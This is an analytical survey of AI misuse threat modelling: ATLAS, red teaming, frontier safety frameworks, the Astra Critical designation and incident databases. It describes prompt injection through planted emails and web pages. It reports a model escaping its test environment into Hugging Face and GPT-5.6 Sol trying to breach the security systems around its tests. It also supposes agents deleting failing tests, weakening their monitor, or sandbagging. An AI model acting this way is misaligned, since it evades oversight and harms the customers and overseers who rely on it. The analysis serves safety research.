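The missing branch appears in *ATLAS* (2026), a list of the ways attackers go after AI systems. It is maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government. The list's two main levels are tactics, which are what an attacker is trying to achieve at some stage, such as gathering information or stealing data, and techniques, which are ways of achieving it. One of the sixteen tactics is "lateral movement", in which an attacker who is already inside an organisation's network moves on to other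 systems there. According to the entry, AI agents may be valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. The coding agent fits that description. An attacker who has got into the customer's network by conventional means could take over the agent and use its access to reach the code, without being a customer or planting any text.

ATLAS also rates the evidence for each technique. The lowest rating, "feasible", means that a technique has worked in a research setting, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). "Demonstrated" means roughly that it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" means that attackers have used it in a real incident. The ratings help a vendor decide which techniques to address first, but they describe past evidence. A feasible technique can become realized as soon as one attacker learns it from published research and uses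 it. MITRE (2026) has moved ATLAS to monthly releases, which should help keep it current.

ATLAS covers attacks on AI, such as poisoning a model's training data. Attacks that use AI, such as a fraudster writing letters with a chatbot, mostly belong in ATT&CK, MITRE's older and larger catalogue of attackers' behaviour. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 ATT&CK techniques and 479 more specific sub-techniques for company networks alone. A vendor needs both catalogues, since a planted email both attacks AI and uses it to attack.

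An earlier way of dividing the field is still common. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar et al., 2019) separates intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert a system, from unintentional ones, in which a system produces a formally correct but unsafe result. It lists eleven intentional failures, including stolen models and poisoned data, and six unintentional ones, including a system that finds an unwanted shortcut to its reward. The distinction helps a company decide whether its security team or its engineers should handle a failure.

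The distinction between intentional and unintentional failures works less well for an agent that reads other people's text. Suppose the coding agent opens a web page containing an instruction to delete a folder, and follows it. The failure is intentional if an attacker wrote the page and unintentional if the page was an honest tutorial for a different program, although the agent has the same defect and the customer loses the same folder in both cases. Misuse by a hostile customer is even harder to classify, because an agent that writes good attack software on request has not failed in any technical sense. A list of ways that machine learning fails can therefore miss this misuse.

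### The 2018 forecast

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues (2018), is the best-known early attempt to forecast misuse. It presents the findings of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford, which brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism, and of the group's further research. It covers only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and leaves out accidents, unemployment and races between well-meaning competitors.

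*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* divides malicious uses into three domains. Digital security covers automated hacking, imitation of people's voices and attacks on AI systems. Physical security covers drones and other machines, including swarms too large for people to steer. Political security covers surveillance, propaganda and faked video. The report describes these political threats as most concerning in authoritarian states.

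They expected three changes across these domains. Existing threats would expand, because AI would do work that had needed skilled people, so more attackers could strike more targets more often. New threats would appear, because AI could do things that people could not and because defenders would deploy AI systems with weaknesses of their own. Typical attacks would become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

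The prediction that AI would expand existing threats has held up best. Brundage and colleagues expected automation to ease the trade-off between the scale of a cyberattack and its effectiveness, and the American and British agencies' accounts from 2026 describe much the same effect. The prediction that attackers would exploit defenders' own AI systems has also come true. The 2018 examples were doctored inputs and poisoned training data. The planted email in the coding agent case is the same kind of attack, although hardly any system in 2018 read email and acted on it.

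The prediction about the character of attacks looks weaker so far. The incidents the NCSC described were not finely targeted. Automated tools tried one organisation's exposed services after another in quick succession. CISA's finding that tactics have not changed is also evidence against new kinds of attack, at least in network intrusion.

The other two domains are harder to judge. On propaganda, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, agrees that AI has made persuasive material much cheaper to produce, but expects its overall effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Cheaper propaganda does not necessarily persuade more people. On physical attacks, Juelich's interviews suggest that one group already uses AI in its combat operations, while the West Point article finds little demonstrated change across terrorism as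 a whole.

The forecast deserves credit, with two reservations. Its five-year window closed in 2023, but the clearest evidence for its main prediction comes from 2026. That prediction, "existing threats will expand", was also hard to get wrong. Still, it came from asking what labour AI would replace, and that question has proved more useful than guesses about particular weapons.

### Red teams and official guidance

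Brundage and colleagues also urged AI researchers to borrow methods from computer security, including red teaming. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. In AI, the red team tries to make a system do harm, and the developer records what worked. An attack tree lists the steps an attacker would need, and a red team tests whether they are possible. To test the coding agent, the vendor could give a red team a developer's email address and a week to get one confidential file out of a dummy company.

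If the testers succeed, the vendor knows that the attack can work, but it learns much less if they fail. Suppose one planted email in 1,000 would work, and the testers send 200. The chance that all 200 fail is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, so the testers will probably find nothing. If attackers then send 10,000 such emails to customers, about ten will succeed. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which would raise that number.

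Automation is one way to close the gap. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez and colleagues (2022) used one model to write test questions for a chatbot and a second program to flag its offensive replies. They found tens of thousands of such replies, far more than a few human testers could have collected. But the search could find only what the flagging program could detect. An automated tester that looks for leaked files, for example, will not detect that the agent has weakened a password check.

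Red teams also need instructions about whom to imitate. A tester who plays a bored teenager will try different things from one who plays a foreign intelligence service, and may give up sooner. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office played would-be terrorists when they tested chatbots in 2026.

The main US guidance on misuse is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), or AI 800-1, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It covers general-purpose models that people could use to cause serious harm. Its first objective is to anticipate misuse, which includes profiling possible attackers, before the developer measures the risk and decides whether to release the model. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) describes the practices as voluntary.

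The NIST guidance is also still a draft. NIST published the second version in January 2025 and took comments until 15 March, so the draft predates most of the agents it now has to cover. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) mentions no later version.

### Working backward from an imagined attack

A red team needs a system to test. For an attack that nobody has yet carried out, analysts can use a pre-mortem, a management technique in which a team assumes its project has already failed and explains why. People tend to find more reasons for an event when they imagine it has already happened.

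*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, covers cyber, biological and chemical attacks. Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock, Antonia Juelich and their co-authors asked which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments would have contributed to such an event. They wrote two hypothetical scenarios and made nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such event may occur. A pre-mortem reverses the usual order of analysis by starting with the deaths and injuries and working back to a decision being made now, such as whether to release a model.

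People can falsify a prediction only if they agree on what counts as the event. In an interview titled *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper counted a terrorist attack as major if it kills or badly injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The group took these thresholds from frontier AI laws. Casper hoped the work would help prevent the first event or, failing that, a second.

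Casper also predicted that terrorists will probably use either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, or a leading closed-weight model that has poor safeguards and stays on its developer's servers. This is more specific than anything in the 2018 forecast's summary, but people could still dispute whether it came true. It rules out only a closed model with good safeguards, and few people would call the safeguards good after a successful attack. To test the prediction properly, someone would have to rate the leading models' safeguards and publish the ratings before an attack.

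The nine predictions as a whole are limited in another way: nobody can score them until the disaster happens, and then only against one case. They are useful before then because a developer who disagrees with one has to say which step in the scenario would fail. That is more productive than arguing about whether AI terrorism is likely.

### Adversaries that analysts already know

Casper called the likely types of attack easy to predict, because companies and government institutes already worry mainly about biological, chemical and cyber risks. A sceptic could object that if analysts and institutions rely on each other to decide which attacks to consider, both are unlikely to notice any others. The pre-mortem leaves out conventional terrorist attacks, such as bombings, but an opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) argued that AI companies should give them similar importance to chemical,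 biological, radiological and nuclear attacks.

According to an article from the Combating Terrorism Center, senior officials in the Bush administration were so preoccupied with states such as Iraq before the September 2001 attacks that they discounted al-Qaeda. Letters containing anthrax arrived weeks after the attacks and greatly influenced the administration's thinking. The FBI eventually concluded that an American government scientist, rather than a hostile state or al-Qaeda, had sent them.

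Similar habits may be shaping work on AI. An article in War on the Rocks argued that national security thinkers focus by default on rivalry between states, which AI companies also have reasons to emphasise, and that freely available models get less scrutiny than those of the big laboratories. Another Combating Terrorism Center article looks at people who resent technology itself because it has taken their work, left their lives without meaning or seems to threaten humanity. Such a person might attack the coding agent to discredit it through a spectacular public failure. They would have no interest in quietly stealing code, which is what most of the attack tree brings to mind.

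Data on real attackers give the objection some support. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. An attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation. Skill alone would therefore have been a poor basis for ranking these accounts. However, the score is Anthropic's own, and the sample contains only people whom the company caught and could describe in detail.

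Guru and colleagues also found that ATT&CK had no entries for the behaviour that distinguished the most dangerous attackers: having an AI agent run successive stages of an attack and decide for itself what to do next. Anthropic had disclosed a spying campaign of this kind in November 2025. The security company SCYTHE reports that a later release of ATT&CK, published after that campaign, added an AI-orchestrated campaign and new techniques for attackers' use of AI tools.

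In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem", after the Roman poet. They accept that the problem is serious and propose that analysts imagine disasters more systematically. Their process combines quantitative analysis with catastrophic scenarios that people generate and refine. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

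Insurers can price only the attacks that someone has described to them, so pricing does more to test existing guesses than to add new ones. A better defence of starting from the adversary is that much of the analysis does not depend on knowing who the adversary is. The attack tree's step "taking over a developer's account" applies equally to a spy, a teenager and a former employee. Misuse cases start from what is worth protecting, which an analyst can list without guessing who wants it. Evidence from network intrusions also supports this defence, because new attackers with AI mostly exploit old weaknesses, and a vendor who has fixed those is safer even from attackers it never imagined. The objection still mostly holds for rare attacks with new aims, like the one meant to discredit the agent.

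*Declare and Justify*, a 2024 paper on AI evaluations, argues that developers should openly state and defend the assumption that analysts have considered every relevant threat from the next generation of models. The paper concludes that developers might one day be able to justify this assumption for misuse, but cannot yet because AI threat modelling is too new. For autonomous AI systems, it considers the assumption infeasible to justify. Starting from the adversary helps least with these systems, because an emergent failure has no adversary whose aims and resources an analyst could study.

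## Starting from the model: dangerous capabilities and thresholds

Frontier developers mostly start from the model. They cannot list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance, but they can test what it can do before they release it. If a model cannot find and exploit a flaw in well-defended software, nobody can get it to do so through any of the thousands of products built on it. One set of tests on the model therefore saves vendors from having to test each product for the same capability.

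The approach also gives companies more time to prepare. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is based on the view that only a limited number of AI capabilities could create new risks of severe harm. A company that has identified those capabilities can keep measuring them as its models improve and prepare safeguards before it needs them. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company did this for biology in June 2025, when it set out extra safeguards as its models approached a threshold.

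The weak point of the argument is the claim that a model "cannot" do something. A model may fail a test because the testers prompted it badly or gave it the wrong tools. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, lists among the shared features an intention to run evaluations that do not underestimate a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, but the developers' argument needs an upper bound. To address this, OpenAI adds safety margins and sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold because nobody could rule it out.

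### Five criteria for tracking a capability

OpenAI published the current text of the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Its staff first gather evidence about possible severe harms from their own research, outside experts, industry bodies and the US government. They then decide whether a capability belongs in a Tracked Category, which means that OpenAI tests for it at every release the framework covers and prepares safeguards in advance. To qualify, the capability must create a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

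1. Plausible. Someone can describe a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable. Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe. The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
4. Net new. Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
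5. Instantaneous or irremediable. People feel the harm as soon as it happens, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI currently tracks three capabilities: help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. Unlike the other two, faster research injures nobody directly. OpenAI tracks it because a hard-to-notice acceleration could bring new dangers faster than the company can find and contain them.

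If a capability might cause severe harm but does not meet all five criteria, OpenAI can put it in a Research Category and work on threat models and tests for it. The Research Category covers five areas. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction. Sandbagging means performing differently in a safety test than in real use. Autonomous replication and adaptation is a model's ability to survive, copy itself and gather resources. Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers and planting flaws in safety software. The fifth area is nuclear and radiological weapons.

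Four of the five Research Categories concern what a model might do on its own, so most of the emergent failures are on the research list. Two of the definitions, for sandbagging and for undermining safeguards, also mention propensity, which is what a model tends to do. Research Categories usually have lower status because the threat model or the measurements are immature. This is understandable, since a threshold that nobody can measure would not trigger anything. But a hazard can then miss the stricter treatment because the science is young, however bad the harm would be. The Research Categories do have some force. For example, if a model reaches a threshold in any Tracked Category, OpenAI requires a separate report on safeguards against misalignment.

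### High and Critical

Each Tracked Category has two capability thresholds. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases the model. A Critical capability opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

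| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without people when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
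| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed |

The two cybersecurity levels are closer than the table suggests. OpenAI has elsewhere described High as including working remote attacks through unknown flaws in well-defended systems. Critical differs mostly in how many systems the model can break into and how little human help it needs, and OpenAI puts no number on "many" in the definition.

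When a model approaches a threshold, OpenAI staff write one report on its capabilities and another on the safeguards. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews both reports, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. Senior management decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. For a Critical model, the written rule requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

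Experts disagreed about the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. Some specialists still commended the company for publishing the update voluntarily.

### The coding agent under the five criteria

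The criteria are easiest to judge by the hazards they leave out. Here are six hazards of the coding agent, most of which appeared under the earlier methods.

| Hazard | Result | Deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile customer has the agent run whole attacks on hospitals, banks and power companies | Tracked | Passes all five |
| A planted email makes the agent leak one customer's code | Drops out | Severe |
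| A developer approves a change in which the agent has deleted a failing test | Drops out | Severe, net new |
| The agent's insulin pump software injures patients | Drops out | Net new, and probably severe |
| The agent puts small flaws into thousands of companies' products over several years | Drops out | Instantaneous or irremediable, and perhaps measurable |
| The agent weakens a program that is supposed to monitor it | Research Category | Measurable |

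The hostile customer case passes the "net new" test because a small gang could not have mounted such attacks at that price in 2021, even though some governments already could. The insulin pump example fails it because bad software was injuring patients long before language models existed. The claim that this criterion should also decide which hazards matter most is separate and more disputed.

The small flaws are the most troubling omission. Suppose 20,000 companies each lose $2 million a year to them. The losses would total $40 billion a year and reach $200 billion in five years, which meets the monetary test for severity. But the harm would never arrive all at once, and each company could repair its own products when it found the flaws, so the hazard is excluded even though it costs as much as a catastrophe.

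OpenAI deliberately sets a high bar for what its framework covers, so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and deals with lesser harms by other means. That is reasonable for the developer, but it gives the vendor of the coding agent very little help. The one tracked hazard depends mainly on the model, which the vendor did not build, and a capability threshold doesn't help the vendor decide whether the agent should be able to send email.

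### How Astra came to be designated Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. Tests of Astra, a model still in development, later showed such a large improvement that on 6 August staff concluded they could not rule out a Critical capability, the next level up. OpenAI announced this the next day. It moved Astra into more isolated test environments, began to monitor it wherever it worked as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements.

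OpenAI had already slowed training after a different one of its models broke out of its test environment in July and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for the latest models the company intended to deploy. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until 28 August.

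On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold, the first to do so. The evidence came from automated tests and from work led by experts:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have met some of these flaws in its training data, so the score alone proved little.
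- OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. People had disclosed these flaws only between June and August 2026. Astra succeeded much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote far less text to do it. Along the way it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
- In the expert-led work, Astra took control of a computer through a well-defended browser when the browser opened a prepared file. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to raise an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

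This is much stronger evidence of a dangerous capability than a benchmark score, but it is less clear that it meets the exact definition. The definition requires working attacks on "many" critical systems, or new kinds of attack that the model devises when given a general goal. The published examples from the expert-led work cover only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI presumably had more evidence than it published. Even if it didn't, extrapolating was reasonable, because a model that can defeat two of the hardest targets can probably defeat easier ones.

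In the same announcement, OpenAI declared the safeguards good enough for release. It had to guard against both people misusing Astra and Astra acting without authorisation. On misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used tricks to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, at least one of five would succeed about 36% of the time (1 − 0.915⁵ ≈ 0.36). This is why OpenAI also needs the filters and account checks it has behind the refusals. Because of those layers, and because attempts are seldom independent, the 36% is not an estimate of successful attacks.

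To test whether models would take unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave them very hard or impossible tasks and left the surrounding security systems open to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual production safeguards removed, tried to get into those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried. This test measures propensity, and it was a major factor in the decision to release, even though capability alone had triggered the designation.

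OpenAI planned to make Astra generally available but to limit access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities, first to a small group of testers and later to a wider programme for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company warned the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

The threshold clearly changed what OpenAI did, since the company delayed parts of a flagship model's development and release and paid for expensive monitoring. But it is hard to tell whether OpenAI followed its rule about halting development. Smaller-scale training continued in August under tighter controls, when the company had said only that it could not rule out Critical. It then announced the Critical designation and said that the safeguards were adequate at the same time. *Path to Astra* lists the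 safeguards and several test results, but it gives no general Critical standard that an outsider could compare them with.

### What has changed since the 2025 framework

By then OpenAI had already announced that it would revise the framework. On 18 August it wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing one, and promised to combine its safeguards for training and deployment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that one reason for the revision was that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Safeguards that depend on an estimate of a model's capabilities fail when that estimate is too low.

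OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version since, but it has published a series of partial replacements. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

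OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once employees use the model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code, which OpenAI calls a major change in the danger.

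The 2025 framework tightens safeguards when the model's abilities cross a threshold. The November arrangement also changes safeguards when the model's affordances change, even if its abilities stay the same. The same reasoning would lead the coding agent's vendor to review the agent again before giving it access to email.

Twelve days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the proposal as an agreement among AI laboratories that would require safeguards before each increase in capability. The proposal is for the industry and does not amend OpenAI's own thresholds.

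Who now applies those thresholds is also disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### The EU Code's wider search

OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework, unlike the Preparedness Framework, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its bar for severe harm is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not Tracked Categories. The upper two of its three cyberattack tiers repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical definitions almost word for word, so OpenAI now uses the same capability scale with two different definitions of severe harm.

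The European requirements come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives providers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code covers "systemic risks", which are roughly large-scale risks that come from the most advanced capabilities and can spread through the many products built on a model.

Every provider starts with four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The provider must also search for others. It lists the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on research, incident reports, and what it knows about its own and similar models. Next it examines the source and nature of each risk, including how fast the harm would spread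 and whether anyone could reverse it. It then decides which of the risks are systemic and develops scenarios for them.

The Code's list of sources is much broader than a list of dangerous abilities. Applied to the model inside the coding agent, it would prompt questions such as these:

- Capabilities: can the model find unknown flaws in software, or tell when someone is testing it?
- Propensities: does it tend to delete failing tests, hide mistakes or resist correction?
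- Affordances: which tools can it use, and does it have access to email?
- Other sources: how many people use it, how closely does anyone oversee it, and how easily could someone steal it or remove its safeguards?

The small flaws in thousands of products would at least get onto this list, because the number of users counts as a source of risk and the harm need not be sudden. A provider might still decide that these flaws are not systemic. The Code lists characteristics to weigh but gives no figures, so two honest providers could reach different answers. The Code also applies to the model's provider, who may know little about what a vendor has connected to the model.

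One published result suggests that the wider search for systemic risks does not always find much. OpenAI describes a structured process that draws on internal research, outside experts and government agencies, and it identified exactly the four systemic risks that the Code had already named. Those may be the only ones, but a company that treated the named risks as the whole task would probably report the same result. Manipulation, one of the four, has no tiers yet, and OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better way to deal with it than testing beforehand.

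### How the developers' frameworks compare

Google DeepMind and Anthropic also tie safeguards to what their models can do. Google DeepMind's framework sets thresholds, called "critical capability levels", for manipulation and instrumental reasoning as well as weapons, cyberattack and AI research. Instrumental reasoning is roughly a model's ability to work out ways around human control in pursuit of a goal. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, issued in February 2026, separates the safeguards Anthropic intends to apply whatever its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry would need to adopt.

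The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the non-profit SaferAI published in December 2025 and has since revised. It scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher initially scored how the frameworks identify, analyse and treat risks, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The team scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which is no longer current.

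Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. On identifying risks, OpenAI led with 32%, ahead of Anthropic (26%), Meta (23%), and Google DeepMind and xAI (22% each), and the median was 16%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 47%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from not adopting practices that at least one competitor already uses.

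Nine of the twelve companies monitor only two to four kinds of risk, and most do not explain why they chose those and left out others. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk but do not explain why the excluded risks fail them. Cohere says it leaves out self-replication because studies of it are limited and lack mature methods. This is the same "measurable" criterion, used here to justify not monitoring a risk. Only Meta and xAI publish concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways, and no company publishes figures for the probability and severity of the risks it has identified. OpenAI has since written that it estimates both for three of its four systemic risks, but its description of that work contains no figures.

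Every company scored between 0% and 10% on having a process to discover kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. This is the most serious finding for the capability approach, because a company can measure a known ability carefully and still have no procedure for noticing that a different one has become dangerous.

The team scored only the written frameworks, so a company with good habits but a vague document scores badly, and a company may score well even if it breaks its promises. The team checked whether a commitment was present but did not judge whether the threshold was in the right place. The criteria come from a proposal that members of the same group had written, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. None of this much affects the finding about unknown risks, because those scores are so low that only an extraordinary difference of opinion could turn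 them into good ones.

Companies can also change or remove their thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cybersecurity tests. The final framework, published in August, omitted them. Several other companies measure risk partly against what their competitors have released, which could lower standards across the industry without any one company appearing to lower its own.

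Outside oversight was another weak area, and at least one company has since acted on it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would begin to examine OpenAI's work from inside the company. They are to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The listed tasks do not include finding hazards that OpenAI has not thought of, although people with that much access may well find some.

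## Starting from the record: incidents, misuse reports and risk catalogues

Some analysts think the search for hazards should begin with records of what people have tried and what has gone wrong, rather than with tests of what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm. Their case is strong, because anyone building a threat model has to guess whether people would bother with an attack and whether it would work, unless a well-documented incident has already shown both.

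Records also include harms that few people would have thought to predict. In early 2026, scammers reportedly used AI-generated pictures of two Florida families' missing dogs to demand money for vet bills. Lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York firm, reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion that contained AI-generated errors. Both harms fall far below the thresholds in developers' safety frameworks, and neither requires an especially capable model.

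For *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), Marchal, Xu and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied about 200 media reports of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024. Much of the misuse consisted of impersonating people or faking evidence, usually to sway opinion, defraud somebody or make money. Most cases needed little technical skill, so a developer that had prepared only for sophisticated attacks would have been unprepared for most of them.

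### How an event gets into a database

A non-profit maintains the AI Incident Database, which is modelled on older databases in aviation and computer security. Anyone can submit a report of harm or near harm from an AI system in use, and the database groups reports about the same event under one numbered incident. Incident numbers had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026. Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025.

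*AI Incident Roundup*, a quarterly summary by the editor Daniel Atherton (2026), sorts the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 by theme. Scams and impersonation account for 27 and political influence for 25. Another 19 are errors in court filings, journalism and other formal records, and 18 involve robots, self-driving cars and other physical systems. Only 11 are cases in which AI agents or attackers with AI tools acted on accounts, money or computer systems, though these would interest the coding agent's vendor most.

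The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to search the news instead of relying on submissions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has said that it scans 150,000 news sources and collects more than a million stories a day. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event, a circumstance or a series of events that could plausibly lead to an incident, so the term covers dangerous conditions as well as near misses.

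According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a language model labels each event from a summary and then labels each article about it. The event's final label is the most common one among its articles. For example, if the model labels an event an incident but labels two of its three articles hazards, the event's final label is hazard.

The monitor listed about 14,245 incidents and hazards in early April 2026 and about 18,935 by 10 November, a third more. But the total fell from about 17,629 around 14 September to about 17,048 two days later, presumably because the software had merged or relabelled some entries. It also includes events that most people would not count as AI going wrong. One November entry is a German official's forecast that AI will cost 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and another is Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre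 parts. The total therefore overstates the number of times AI has hurt somebody by an unknown amount.

### Grading the harm with a language model

A list of incidents is hard to use until it is sorted. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, runs a tracker that uses a language model to classify every case in the AI Incident Database. The classifications include whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the cause was intentional, and what kind of risk was involved.

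It also rates severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 types of harm, each with five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. Ten of the types come from a scheme by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the Initiative added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation. Every incident gets a rating for every type, so if the coding agent leaked a customer's code, the leak might rate high for financial loss and Negligible for physical harm. An incident is also rated Negligible for any type of harm that nobody reported. The scale rates one incident at a time, so it misses harm that builds up over many events, such as lost jobs or the small flaws in thousands of companies' products.

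MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes the group's pilot test of this method. Two people with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on answers. Eight language models classified the same incidents, and several matched the agreed answers on severity at least as well as the two people had matched each other.

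The model had to beat only a low standard, because the two people had not agreed very well. Their score for severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The comparison also used only ten incidents, and the pilot covered only the ten original harm types. Results on causes were more reassuring, as every model comfortably beat the human standard. The tracker's figures on who caused harm, and whether they meant to, are therefore probably more reliable than its severity ratings.

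The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the share of incidents caused on purpose rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The share due to an AI system's lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for about half of all reports.

Failures can increase even as their share of incidents falls. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that incident reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, so the total grew to 2.25 times its starting level (1.5 × 1.5). A category whose share halved in that time would still have 1.125 times as many incidents as before (2.25 × 0.5). The databases also don't record how much AI is used, so a rising count doesn't establish that AI has become more dangerous per use.

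### What the press notices

Most entries in these databases began as news stories, so they reflect what journalists cover and what the databases' editors search for. Atherton acknowledges this. After reports of faked videos around Kosovo's election, he searched the local press for earlier cases that foreign media had ignored. Fourteen of the 25 political incidents in the May to July batch concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, so the batch is not a representative sample of political deepfakes worldwide.

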